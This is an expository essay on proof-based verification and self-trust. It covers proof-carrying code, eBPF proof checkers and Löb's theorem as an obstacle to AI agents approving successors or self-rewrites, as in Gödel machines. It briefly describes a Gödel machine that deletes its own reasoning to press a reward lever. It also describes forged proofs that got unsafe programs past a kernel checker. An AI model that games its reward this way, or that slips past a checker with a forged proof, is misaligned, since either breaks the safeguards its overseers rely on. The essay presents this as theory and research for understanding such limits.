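A Rust programmer doesn't usually write a proof for the compiler. Necula and Lee went further with proof-carrying code, which they designed to let the kernel of an operating system, the central program that controls the machine, run untrusted users' code at full speed. The kernel publishes its safety rules, and anyone who wants to run code inside it must attach a proof that the code obeys them.

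One example is a kernel table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. A user's code may read both parts of its own entry, but it may write the data word only if the tag is not 0. The kernel works backwards through the code from the last instruction to compute the statement that needs a proof. Each write adds the condition that the write is permitted, and each branch adds the assumption under which the program takes it.

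Suppose the code writes to the data word without checking the tag. The statement to prove is then "writing the data word is permitted", which does not follow from the rules because the tag might be 0. If the code instead reads the tag first and skips the write when the tag is 0, the statement becomes "if the tag is not 0, writing the data word is permitted", along with a simple condition about reading the tag. The proof is very short because the main statement is one of the kernel's own rules. The kernel rejects the program without the check even if every tag in the table is nonzero and running it would do no harm.

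Necula and Lee tested the idea on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic an application wants to receive. The kernel took between 1 and 3 milliseconds to check each proof, and after that the filters needed no further checks. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula reports that the filters ran ten times as fast as equivalent ones written in the interpreted language commonly used for the purpose. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the altered code is still safe.

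Finding the proofs was harder. Necula and Lee generated them automatically for their filters, which contained no loops, but they warned that the general problem can't be fully automated. For a loop, the prover needs a statement that stays true on every pass, and Necula calls finding such statements the main difficulty. The producer can spend as long as needed on this before delivering the code, or add checks that make it easier. Necula doubted that the method would scale to programs of realistic size, and thought compilers that produce the proofs while translating the code were more promising. His later textbook chapter, also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, describes a system that handled very large programs.

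The rules that such a system trusts correspond to the theory T. The textbook's system for Java used about 150 of them, and a single false rule could make it accept a bad program. Necula admits that in his early experiments he chose the rules for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly", adding more as he needed them.

### Proofs in the Linux kernel

The same choice now arises in the Linux kernel with eBPF, a system that lets users load small programs into the kernel if a built-in checker, the verifier, approves them first. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program's first call writes up to 800 bytes into an 800-byte buffer and returns the number written, u. Its second call starts at byte u and may write at most 800 − u bytes, so it cannot write past the end of the buffer.

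The verifier tracks the range of each number separately. It calculates that u and 800 − u each lie between 0 and 800, but it doesn't record that they always add up to 800. It therefore adds the two upper limits, concludes that the second call might reach byte 1600, and rejects the program. A 33-step proof, which takes up 852 bytes, assumes that the second call runs past byte 800 and derives a contradiction, which rules this out. Two earlier systems let the kernel accept such proofs when its own analysis fails, and Cai and colleagues say that these systems have allowed thousands of safe programs that the kernel used to reject.

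This rejection happened because the verifier's method was too crude to work without a proof, although one existed. Undecidability was not the cause, since the number u has only 801 possible values and a computer could try them all. Harmless(c), by contrast, cannot be proved in T.

The Linux example also shows that a sound theory isn't enough if the program that checks the proofs is faulty. While formalising the checker in one of the earlier systems, about five thousand lines of code, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs. For some proof steps, the checker accepted the user's conclusion without checking that it followed from the premises. They showed that an attacker could forge a proof and get an unsafe program past a safety check.

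Their replacement, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid arguments. They also proved that its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of the input. Without such a limit, a checker that always halts could still take so long over one proof that it blocks the kernel. On a collection of 1,891 proofs, Keel accepted every proof that the old checker accepted, as well as 16 valid ones that the old checker had rejected. It also rejected the forgeries. Users still have to trust the part of the kernel that generates the statements to be proved, and the compiler that translates Keel into machine code.

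### Are the rejected programs only odd ones?

Programs without proofs are not all like c, which a parent could ignore, and they do not have to be very large. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built one for ZFC, the set theory that underlies most modern mathematics. Their program is a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. It has 7,910 states, which are roughly the rows of its instruction table, and its description takes 157,819 bits, or just under 20 kilobytes. If a somewhat stronger theory is consistent, the machine runs forever but ZFC cannot prove that it does. *The Busy Beaver Competition* reports later claims of machines with 5,349 and then 1,919 states.

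Yedidia and Aaronson's machine looks for a counterexample to a statement about graphs (networks of points and lines) by the mathematician Harvey Friedman, rather than looking through proofs as c does. If the statement is true, ZFC is consistent. They could program this search without encoding the rules of formal logic, though they concede that a direct search for contradictions might need as few states or even fewer. A reader who didn't know this background might take the machine for an ordinary search program, so an unprovable program need not look contrived.

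The machine is still an unlikely successor, because Yedidia and Aaronson designed it so that ZFC could not prove that it runs forever. They also built machines that stop only if they find a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture or to the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers. Nobody knows whether ZFC can prove that these run forever. A parent using such a search could put a guard on whatever it does with the result.

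The register successor is a more serious case, because the parent has a use for it. The successor already has a verifier as a safeguard, but the verifier checks whether a pair comes with a valid proof in T. The successor is therefore harmless only if what T proves about these pairs is true, and c is harmless only if T is consistent. In both cases the parent has to trust T. Is that enough to make the gate reject the register successor as well?

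## Why does the Löbian obstacle remain after the successor's code has been checked?

The gate rejects the register successor even though nothing is wrong with its code and the parent can prove in T that it works as described. The successor acts on proofs, so the parent also has to show that whatever it proves is true. Reading more code does not help with this, because it is a question about T.

### How far the code takes the parent

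In their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give the parent and the successor the same goal, G, and the same rule. Each performs an action b only if it has a proof in T of the sentence b → G, "if I perform b, then G holds". In the register world, G can be "the final payoff is at least 0", and b → G amounts to Safe(b). Building the successor is an action, so the parent needs a proof in T that G will hold if it builds the successor.

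Reading the code gives the parent a proof of the code sentence, a general form of line 1 in its earlier argument:

> For every action b, if the successor performs b, then □(b → G).

The parent can prove this without predicting which action the successor will choose, as the Vingean principle requires. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the parent needs such a proof for only one program, which it chooses itself.

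What the parent wants is the goal sentence:

> For every action b, if the successor performs b, then G.

Suppose that the successor performs some action b. By the code sentence, there is a finite text that is a valid proof in T and ends with b → G. If b → G is also true, then G follows at once, since the successor does perform b. So the parent's argument lacks only one step, the trust sentence for b:

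> □(b → G) → (b → G)

The trust sentence is an instance of the soundness schema and concerns only T, not the successor. Even if the parent checked every instruction of the verifier, installed more reliable memory and watched the successor work for a year, it would be no closer to proving the trust sentence.

For some actions b, T proves the conditional "if b → G has a proof, then b → G". It does so whenever it proves b → G, because a proved sentence is still provable after a condition is added. By Löb's theorem, T proves the conditional for no other actions.

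### Löb's theorem, line by line

The proof relies on three facts about provability, which logicians call the derivability conditions.

- *Recording.* If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ. A proof is a finite text, so T can go through it line by line and confirm that it is valid, as a machine did with the proof that 1 + 1 = 2.
- *Combining.* T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ, we can write one after the other and add ψ as the last line, which gives a proof of ψ.
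- *Recording inside T.* T proves □φ → □□φ. This is the recording fact again, but now as a sentence that T itself proves. Writing out the details is tedious, but the idea is the same: anyone who has a proof of φ can turn it into a proof that φ has a proof.

The argument also needs a sentence that refers to its own provability, which we can build much as a program can work with its own text. We number all sentences that have a gap in them and call them templates. We then take the template "if filling template number ___ with its own number gives a provable sentence, then φ" and fill its gap with its own number. The result is a sentence L, and the sentence whose provability L mentions is L itself. T proves this, so it also proves that L is equivalent to □L → φ, which means "if L is provable, then φ".

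Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of the following lines.

1. □φ → φ, by assumption.
2. L → (□L → φ), from the construction of L.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 2, by recording and combining.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 3, by combining.
5. □L → □□L, by recording inside T.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ, from lines 6 and 1.
8. L, from line 7, because L is equivalent to line 7.
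9. □L, from line 8, by recording.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

So if T proves □φ → φ, it proves φ. The proof uses the assumption in line 7 to replace □φ with φ. Without the assumption, T can still prove the lines through line 6, but the proof stops there.

These ten lines work for any sentence φ. Let φ be "writing 3 and 4 pays at least 0", which is false. If T proved the trust sentence for this action, the ten lines would turn it into a proof that writing 3 and 4 is safe, without any mention of sums or products. A theory that proved its own soundness schema for every φ would therefore prove every sentence, including 0 = 1.

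The theorem limits what T can prove about itself, but it gives no reason to doubt T. If the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true, so is every instance of its soundness schema, and hardly anybody doubts the axioms. A person can therefore consistently accept all of T's proofs and also accept that T cannot prove every instance of its own soundness schema.

### One proof and all proofs

A parent can still accept a particular proof, even though it cannot endorse proofs in general. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may perform an action once it has verified some sentence φ. To save work, the machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved φ. The machine can prove that the assistant reasons correctly, but from the report it can conclude only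 □φ, and it needs φ. It has to get the proof and check it line by line, although it can already tell that the check will succeed.

A machine that has a proof of φ does not need the soundness schema to accept φ. Each line of the proof is an axiom of the machine's own theory or follows by one of its rules, so by checking the proof the machine derives φ itself. A proof-checking gate does the same for each program that comes with a proof. But a parent that builds a successor has to accept the successor's conclusions before either machine has the proofs.

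The parent could avoid the problem by writing every pair itself. The successor would send the parent a proof for each pair, and the parent would check the proof before writing the pair. But the successor would then be only an assistant, and the parent would have to keep running and read every proof, however long.

In Weaver's second case, which has no assistant, the machine has a short proof that a proof of φ exists (□φ), but the proof of φ itself is astronomically long. The machine cannot act because it can neither write out the long proof nor infer φ from □φ.

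An obvious repair is to let the machine act on a proof of □φ whenever it could act on a proof of φ. Weaver points out that this settles both of these cases. The designer has in effect vouched for T in the machine's rule, so T no longer has to prove anything about itself.

But the repair fails for general statements, and a parent needs one to cover successor actions that it has not examined. The machine may be able to prove that A(n) is provable for every number n without being able to prove that A(n) holds for every n. In Weaver's example, A(n) is "text number n is not a proof of 0 = 1". T can prove that A(n) is provable for every n. Either text n is not such a proof, and a short calculation shows this, or it is one, and then T is inconsistent and proves everything. But T cannot prove that no text is a proof of 0 = 1, because that would prove its own consistency.

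The repair also fails if the machine proves "φ or □φ" without proving either half. φ should be true whichever half holds, but the new rule covers only a proof of φ or a proof of □φ. Weaver shows that going further and telling the machine to ignore all boxes leads to false conclusions. Peano arithmetic proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1. Without the boxes, this becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", so the machine would conclude that its theory is inconsistent.

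Weaver proposes using a different notion, assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a formal proof in any one system. He adds this notion and axioms for reasoning about it to a theory, and drops the law of excluded middle (that every sentence is either true or false) for sentences that mention it. The enlarged theory proves that each of its own theorems is assertible, and if the original theory is sound, the enlarged one proves no false sentence of arithmetic. But it lacks the principle "if φ is assertible, then φ", and Weaver shows that adding this principle would produce a contradiction. So a machine that uses the theory has to act on assertibility directly, and its designer still has to decide that assertibility is a good enough reason to act.

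### The register successor

The parent in the register example does not trust the suggester, so its proof must cover every text the suggester might send. The parent therefore needs the trust sentence □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every pair a, including 3 and 4. By Löb's theorem, a consistent T cannot prove this sentence for 3 and 4.

T easily proves that writing 3 and 4 loses 1000, but it cannot prove that the verifier will reject every supposed proof that the pair is safe. If T were inconsistent, the suggester could send a valid proof that the pair is safe, and the successor would write it. To rule this out, the parent would have to prove that T is consistent.

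Because the goal is just to avoid a loss, the only missing assumption is that the theory T is consistent. Adding this to T as an axiom is enough to approve the successor. Consistency would not be enough for a goal such as eventually earning 20, as we saw with the search for a contradiction.

The parent may also know something about the suggester, and in that case the outcome depends on what it knows.

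| What the parent can prove about the suggester | Can the parent approve the successor? |
|---|---|
| It only ever proposes 2 and 6 | Yes |
| It tries a fixed list of a million texts and then gives up | Yes, after going through the list itself |
| It proposes either 2 and 6 or 3 and 4, with any text as the supposed proof | No |
| Nothing | No |

When the suggester only proposes 2 and 6, the parent can prove the single possible action safe. With the fixed list, the parent can check all million texts and find out which pair, if any, the successor will write. If the list contains a valid proof about a pair, the parent then has that proof too. In both cases the parent approves the successor because it can show that every pair is either safe or one the successor won't write. It has done the successor's reasoning in advance, so it could write the pair itself.

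If T is consistent, a successor whose suggester might propose 3 and 4 can write exactly the same pairs as one whose suggester proposes only 2 and 6, so it seems hardly more dangerous. But the parent can approve only the second successor, whose suggester never proposes the bad pair.

In a world this small, the parent can put the same guard on the successor as on the program c, and approve the successor because of the guard. The parent then relies on its own arithmetic instead of the successor's proofs, so it doesn't need the verifier. But a parent would want a cleverer successor precisely for actions that can be shown to be good only by a long and ingenious proof. For those actions, the parent's only test is the verifier, which checks whether a proof exists.

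### An exact copy

Suppose the parent considers an exact copy of itself. The copy performs an action only if it has a proof in T that the action achieves G. The parent can confirm this by comparing the two programs character by character. But the parent still needs the trust sentence for every action the copy might take, and T still does not prove it, so the gate rejects the copy.

The parent cannot trust even a program identical to itself, because it has never proved that its own actions are good in general. It has only proved each action good before performing it. From the outside we can see that a parent with a sound theory will never perform a bad action, but the parent cannot prove this in T.

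The good programs that the gate refuses therefore include the parent's own design. Choosing a different program, which was Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's answer to Rice's theorem, does not help, because the approval of any successor that searches freely for proofs in T and acts on them has the same gap. The parent could choose a successor that does not act on proofs, or one whose every action it has already worked out, but then it gives up the abilities that made a successor attractive. Fallenstein and Soares describe the result as an agent that cannot justify "even obviously safe rewrites".

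The problem is worse in a model where an action includes the agent's next internal state. There, an agent that changes nothing has still chosen itself as its successor. If it needs a proof for this choice, as for any other, it cannot justify continuing unchanged unless it has already planned all its later actions.

A designer could hard-code an exception that lets the parent approve any successor that contains the same verifier and follows the same rule. This is a reasonable patch for exact copies, and anyone who believes the axioms of T should accept it. But the parent then approves successors based on their form. A successor with a faster verifier, or one written in another programming language, would need a new exception, which the designer would have to foresee or be available to grant.

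Trusting successors too freely also leads to errors. Fallenstein and Soares show that in their model some naive approaches allow an agent to put off an important task forever, which they call the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent has to write 2 and 6 in its registers, with no deadline, and may assume that whatever its successors prove is true. Tomorrow's version will act only on a proof that the task will get done. Today's agent may trust that proof, so it concludes that the task will get done even if it waits, and it waits. Every later version reasons in the same way, and the registers stay at 0. Each version follows its rule correctly, but the assumption that lets it rely on the next version is false.

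A parent with a stronger theory can approve the successor. Let T₁ be T plus the soundness schema for T, and let T₂ be T₁ plus the soundness schema for T₁. A parent that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T, where the sequence ends. More generally, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states that a parent can prove its successor's theory consistent only if that theory is weaker than its own, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

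### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, the best-known design for a self-improving program that requires proofs, is a useful test of how far the obstacle reaches. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts that run side by side. One part interacts with the environment and earns rewards. The other, the proof searcher, systematically produces pairs of a possible rewrite and a proof. The proofs start from a set of axioms, A, which describe the hardware, the environment, the rewards and the machine's initial code.

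The machine carries out a rewrite once the searcher has proved a target theorem, which states that running the rewrite now gives a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. Utility here is the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life. The rewrite may change anything, including the searcher and the axioms.

Moser and colleagues do not ask whether the infinitely many improvements that such a machine misses include rewrites that would be especially useful to it. Schmidhuber expects that in many cases the machine will keep its proof searcher and only speed up parts of it. What must a proof that such a rewrite is useful assume?

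The target theorem is easier to prove than the goal sentence because it is a comparison. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out, the machine proves which action has the higher expected utility. It never has to prove that its present code is good, because it keeps that code by default. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version of the theorem, under which a rewrite only has to be at least as good as leaving the code alone. If we ignore the few steps needed to install it, an exact copy has the same expected utility as the original, whatever the two go on to do, so the proof is trivial. A Gödel machine with the relaxed rule can therefore replace itself with a copy, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parent cannot do.

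The comparison helps less if the machine is considering building a second machine beside itself. The alternative is then a world without a second machine, so the first machine has to prove that the second machine's actions will do more good than harm. If the second machine also acts on proofs from A, that proof again needs the trust sentence.

Rewrites that change the searcher raise the same problem. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the negligible time the change takes. Suppose a machine has 10,000 steps left to run. It receives 1 unit of reward per step until the searcher finds its next rewrite, q, and a different amount per step after that. The searcher will find q after 1000 steps at its present speed, or after 500 at double speed.

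| Reward per step after q | Total at the present speed | Total at double speed | Gain from the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19,000 | 19,500 | 500 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5,500 | 5,250 | −250 |

The speed-up helps only if q is an improvement, since a harmful q does damage for longer if it is found sooner. At this point the machine can prove only that q will come with a proof from A that it is an improvement. To conclude that q is an improvement, the machine needs "if A proves the target theorem for q, then that theorem is true", which is an instance of the soundness schema for A. By Löb's theorem, A proves this instance only if A already proves the target theorem for q. The machine could find that proof by continuing its search until it reaches q, but then it would no longer need the speed-up.

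If A is sound, the last row of the table never occurs. A human designer who believes the axioms can therefore rule it out and install the faster searcher, but the machine cannot rule it out by a proof from A.

Schmidhuber argues that later rewrites are kept from doing damage because the machine carries out the first rewrite only if it is provably useful with all later rewrites taken into account, so a single proof covers every later level of self-improvement. This correctly describes the target theorem, since the utility it compares runs to the end of the machine's life. But the proof must therefore establish in advance that later rewrites will do no harm, or at least no more harm than they would have done otherwise. This makes the proof harder to find, and for a rewrite that alters the searcher, it may not exist.

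Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, repeat the claim that one target theorem settles all later levels. They also prove that their design for a self-improving program is equivalent, in a sense they define, to the Gödel machine, and conclude that it inherits the machine's optimality guarantee. That guarantee covers the rewrites that the machine proves useful, but it does not ensure that the machine will find any.

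Schmidhuber's optimality theorem also assumes that A is consistent. He makes this assumption from outside the machine, which cannot derive it from A. If A describes a fully predictable environment and a life of known length, consistency ensures that A proves no false target theorems, because a calculation could refute any false one. In other settings, a consistent A might still prove a false target theorem, and the machine would then carry out a harmful rewrite based on a valid proof.

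Schmidhuber argues that Rice's theorem hardly matters for a machine that will meet only a limited number of events, because the theorem is about programs with infinitely many possible inputs. In a predictable environment, such a machine could in principle settle any comparison by calculating both of its possible futures to the end. But the calculation would take at least as long as the futures themselves, so the machine would have no time left to use the answer. To decide sooner, it has to reason about its future proofs without carrying them out, which again requires the trust sentence.

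### Rewrites that a Gödel machine can prove useful

A machine can justify some rewrites without trusting later proofs. Suppose a rewrite earns one extra unit of reward in the next hundred steps, then leaves the machine's memory, clock and surroundings exactly as they would have been without it. From step 101 onwards, the searcher does the same things with or without the rewrite, so the later rewards cancel and the proof only has to cover the first hundred steps.

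One of Schmidhuber's examples comes close to this. It is eight in the evening, the fridge is empty, and the shops close at half past eight. The machine's owner has given it the permanent goal of maximising its reward, which includes avoiding hunger. The machine has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that it should set off now and leave less urgent decisions for later. The proof is easy as long as the trip has little effect on those later decisions. In practice the trip will change what the machine sees and how much time it has left for searching, so the two futures will not match exactly, and a rigorous proof would have to account for the difference.

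The machine can also prove that some rewrites are useful even though they abandon the searcher. Schmidhuber imagines an environment in which pressing a lever repeatedly earns the highest possible reward. The new program only presses the lever, so its utility is easy to calculate. Keeping the old code cannot earn more than the maximum, so the proof does not have to cover what the old searcher might have found. Schmidhuber notes that the machine may delete most of its software there, including the searcher.

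The easiest rewrites to prove useful are therefore those that do not affect the machine's later reasoning and those that end it. It might still be possible to prove in A that a rewrite that changes the searcher is useful, since a clever proof might show that a particular change does no harm even if later proofs go wrong. But Schmidhuber's example of the faster searcher is about as simple as such a rewrite can be, and the straightforward argument for it depends on the soundness of A.

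The machine also cannot repair the gap by editing its axioms. Schmidhuber allows it to replace or extend them with theorems that follow from the original ones. That can save the time of proving those theorems again, but it adds nothing that A did not already imply. A does not prove its own soundness schema, so the machine cannot add the schema this way.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that his machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove. He argues that this should not worry us, because if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, humans cannot do much either. This reply is fair for an open problem such as Goldbach's conjecture, but it does not work for the faster searcher. A human who accepts A can show in a few lines that finding good rewrites sooner is better. This reasoning assumes that A is sound, so it takes place in a theory stronger than A. If the human added that theory to the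 machine's axioms, the machine would approve the faster searcher, provided that the new searcher still worked with the old axioms. To approve a searcher that worked with the new axioms, the machine would need a human to strengthen its axioms again.

One way to avoid the obstacle is to stop requiring proof. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, though they add that he did not show that such agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next. The Gödel machine does calculate with probabilities, but it acts only on a proof about the expected utility, so the obstacle still applies to it. Suppose an agent instead acted on probabilities, assigning 99 per cent to q being an improvement worth 2 units per step and 1 per cent to q being the harmful kind worth 0.5. From the table,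 the speed-up would gain it 0.99 × 500 − 0.01 × 250 = 492.5 units on average, so it would go ahead. This leaves open how an agent should arrive at such a probability, which would have to be an estimate of how reliable its own reasoning is.

Programmers who build self-improving systems today mostly rely on testing rather than proof. Zhang and colleagues report that systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code and is named after Schmidhuber's design, test their rewrites on external benchmarks. This requires no trust sentence, but a good score does not guarantee that the next rewrite will be an improvement.

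## Are the two limits one problem in two forms?

Rice's theorem rules out a gate that judges every program correctly. Löb's theorem stops a parent from approving a successor that searches freely for proofs in the parent's own theory. If these were the same limit, any way around one would also be a way around the other.

### The shared diagonal

Both proofs depend on an object that refers to itself. The contrary program runs a gate on its own text and then acts contrary to the verdict. The sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* traces constructions of this kind to a single scheme, which F. William Lawvere published in 1969.

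The scheme starts with a table. Suppose for now that there are only three programs, A, B and C. The table records what each program does when its input is the text of A, of B and of C.

| | Text of A | Text of B | Text of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Halts | Halts | Loops |
| B | Loops | Loops | Halts |
| C | Halts | Loops | Halts |
| Diagonal reversed | Loops | Halts | Loops |

To get the last row, we go down the diagonal from the top left and reverse each entry. The new row differs from A's row in the first column, from B's in the second and from C's in the third, so none of the three programs behaves like this. Reversing the diagonal of the infinite table of all programs likewise gives a row that matches no program. But if we had a correct halting checker, we could write a program that behaves like that row, because it could use the checker to find each diagonal entry and then do the opposite.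 This is a contradiction, so no correct halting checker exists.

For Löb's theorem, the rows are templates (sentences with a gap) and the columns are the numbers of those templates. Each entry is the sentence we get by filling the row's gap with the column's number. We go down the diagonal again, but now we replace each entry X with "if X is provable, then φ". This time the new row is already in the table, because T can express the substitution, so some template produces that row. Where the row crosses the diagonal, the entry is a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ".

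Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, states the general result behind both arguments. If a table contains every row of the relevant kind, any operation we apply to the diagonal leaves some entry unchanged. Swapping "halts" and "loops" changes every entry, so a row must be missing. Replacing X with "if X is provable, then φ" leaves L unchanged up to equivalence, so no row has to be missing. The undecidability argument therefore uses the contrapositive of the theorem that the Löbian argument uses directly.

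The shared diagonal scheme is weak evidence that the two limits are one problem, because the scheme covers so much. Yanofsky also uses it for Cantor's theorem that a set always has more subsets than members, yet Cantor's theorem and the halting problem are not usually considered one problem. Higuchi stresses that each application needs work of its own, and that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not follow just from choosing a different operation on the diagonal. Löb's theorem also needs more than the diagonal. It relies on the derivability conditions, including the condition that whenever T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is provable in T. The halting argument does not need these conditions.

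Yanofsky's version of Löb's argument shows how much depends on these conditions. He leaves out provability and replaces each entry X with "if X, then φ", which gives a sentence C equivalent to "if C, then φ". Suppose C is true. Then "if C, then φ" is true, and φ follows. This proves "if C, then φ", which is equivalent to C, so C is true and therefore φ is true. Since φ can be any sentence, the argument proves everything. Yanofsky calls the result a paradox and leaves it unresolved.

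A theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, which Yanofsky derives a page earlier, blocks this argument. No consistent theory like T has a formula that correctly expresses "sentence number n is true" for every sentence in its own language. T therefore has no template that turns the number of X into "if X is true, then φ", so the sentence C does not exist. T does have a formula for "sentence number n is provable". If provability replaces truth, the argument stops at the step from □φ to φ. Löb's theorem shows that if T can prove that step, it can also prove φ.

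### Two routes to incompleteness

The two limits also share consequences. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, there is some sentence that a sound theory like T can neither prove nor refute. *Incompleteness Ex Machina* (Oberhoff 2019) derives this from the undecidability of the halting problem. Suppose that for every program, T proved either that it halts or that it runs forever. We could then find out whether any given program halts by going through all possible texts until we found a proof of one or the other. The search would always end, and because T is sound, the answer would be right. But no algorithm can decide this for every program, so there must be at least one program for which T proves neither.

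Oberhoff also constructs such a program, P. It searches all texts for a proof in T that P runs forever, and halts if it finds one. The program that writes 5 if it finds a proof that it is harmless uses the same idea in the register world. If a proof that P runs forever existed, P would find it and halt, and T could prove from the record of its run that P halts. T would then be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, P runs forever and T cannot prove that it does. If T is also sound, it cannot prove that P halts either, because P does not halt.

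A theory that is consistent but not sound might still prove this falsehood. For every number n, it could prove that P is still running after n steps, and also prove that P eventually halts. J. Barkley Rosser closed this gap in 1936, and Oberhoff turns Rosser's method into a program that searches for a proof that it halts or a proof that it runs forever. The program halts if it first finds a proof that it runs forever, and loops forever if it first finds a proof that it halts. In either case, the record of its run contradicts the proof, so a consistent T proves neither statement.

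*Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) derives incompleteness from an easier version of the halting problem. The checker must be right about programs that eventually answer yes or no, but may give either answer for programs that run forever. No such checker can exist, because a program could run the checker on itself and then give the opposite answer. A consistent theory that settled every sentence would make such a checker possible.

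As we saw with the program c, the second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is 0 = 1, because the consistency of T is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1.

We can also go the other way, from the second incompleteness theorem to Löb's theorem:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let U be T with the extra axiom "not φ".
2. U proves that φ is not provable in T.
3. If U were inconsistent, T would prove φ, because deriving a contradiction from "not φ" is a way of proving φ. So by line 2, U proves its own consistency.
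4. By the second incompleteness theorem, U is inconsistent.
5. So T proves φ.

Löb's theorem and the second incompleteness theorem are thus two forms of one result. The halting problem seems to be a third, because Oberhoff's proof of the second theorem uses P again. We have just shown that if T is consistent, P runs forever. T can prove this too, so if T could prove its own consistency, it could also prove that P runs forever. P would then find this proof and halt, which would make T inconsistent.

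But this argument uses one particular program, not the undecidability of halting, and it needs T to reproduce an argument about its own proofs. Undecidability involves no theory, and the contrary program defeats a gate that runs tests or tosses coins just as it defeats one that looks for proofs. So the halting problem leads directly to the first incompleteness theorem, but the second also requires that T can formalize reasoning about its own proofs.

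### A parent that uses set theory

If the two limits were one problem, removing the Löbian obstacle should also make programs easier to check. We can test this with a parent that proves theorems in ZFC set theory and a successor that acts on proofs in Peano arithmetic.

ZFC can define truth for the sentences of arithmetic because it can treat the whole numbers as one set. The definition starts with equations between particular numbers and then defines the truth of longer sentences in terms of their parts. For example, "for every n, A(n)" is true if A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all true. As Higuchi points out, Tarski's theorem does not exclude a truth definition in a stronger language. With its definition of truth, ZFC can prove that the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true and that the rules of inference lead only from true sentences to true sentences. By induction on the length of the proof,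 everything Peano arithmetic proves is true.

This gives the parent the trust sentence for every pair of numbers, including 3 and 4. The parent can approve the register successor without any information about the suggester.

A stronger theory removes the Löbian obstacle for successors with weaker theories, but the parent still cannot judge all programs, because it is itself a program and Rice's theorem applies whatever axioms it uses. If it accepts only successors that come with a proof in ZFC that they are harmless, it will reject infinitely many harmless ones, such as a version of c that looks for a contradiction in ZFC. If the successor also acts on proofs in ZFC, the Löbian obstacle returns.

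### Limits on running time and proof length

To remove undecidability instead, suppose that every program must stop within a fixed number of steps and every proof must fit within a fixed number of characters. A gate can then judge any program by running it, as the bounded searcher of Moser and colleagues does. Whether a sentence has a proof is also decidable, since there are only finitely many texts to check.

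□ₖφ means that φ has a proof in T of at most k characters. For any particular k and φ, T proves the trust sentence □ₖφ → φ. If φ has such a proof, T proves φ and therefore also the trust sentence. If it has none, T can prove this by checking every text of up to k characters, and the trust sentence follows because its "if" part is false. So Löb's theorem in its original form does not apply here. But this check is infeasible in practice, because an alphabet of 100 characters and a limit of 1000 give more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts.

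Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, and a function f(k) that limits the length of proofs. Suppose T proves, in one statement covering every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The function f may grow slowly, but it has to grow faster than the number of digits in k, with some allowance for the overhead of encoding proofs.

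Critch's proof follows the same steps as the original but counts characters. The self-referring sentence is now equivalent to "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g grows more slowly than f. Combining two proofs adds only a few characters. Proving that a proof exists adds more, and Critch estimates that the number is roughly proportional to the length of that proof. If the total stays below f(k), the assumption about p(k) applies and the argument works.

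The time limit stops the contrary program because that program has to run the gate, which takes longer than the limit allows. Critch's sentence gets past a length limit because it only has to mention its own proofs, without going through them. A limit of one million characters takes seven digits to write down, so even a short sentence can be about very long proofs.

What remains of the obstacle is a cost. Suppose that T is consistent and that φ is false, for example "writing 3 and 4 pays at least 0". Suppose also that recording a proof takes four times as many characters as the proof itself, and that k is one million. We can repeat Critch's argument for this one case, ignoring small terms:

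1. Let L be equivalent to "if L has a proof of at most 200,000 characters, then φ".
2. If L has such a proof, recording it takes up to 800,000 characters. Together the two give a proof of φ of about a million characters.
3. By the trust sentence □ₖφ → φ, φ is then true. This proves L.
4. If the proof of L in lines 1 to 3 has at most 200,000 characters, the condition in L is met, and T proves φ.

T can refute φ, so if T is consistent, the proof of L must be longer than this. The proof of the trust sentence makes up nearly all of it, so that proof must have about 200,000 characters or more. A single page is therefore not enough for the parent to justify trusting proofs of a million characters. The parent can still approve the successor if its own limit is far enough above the successor's. Critch's theorem does not settle whether it can approve a successor with the same limit, which depends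 on the details of the proof system.

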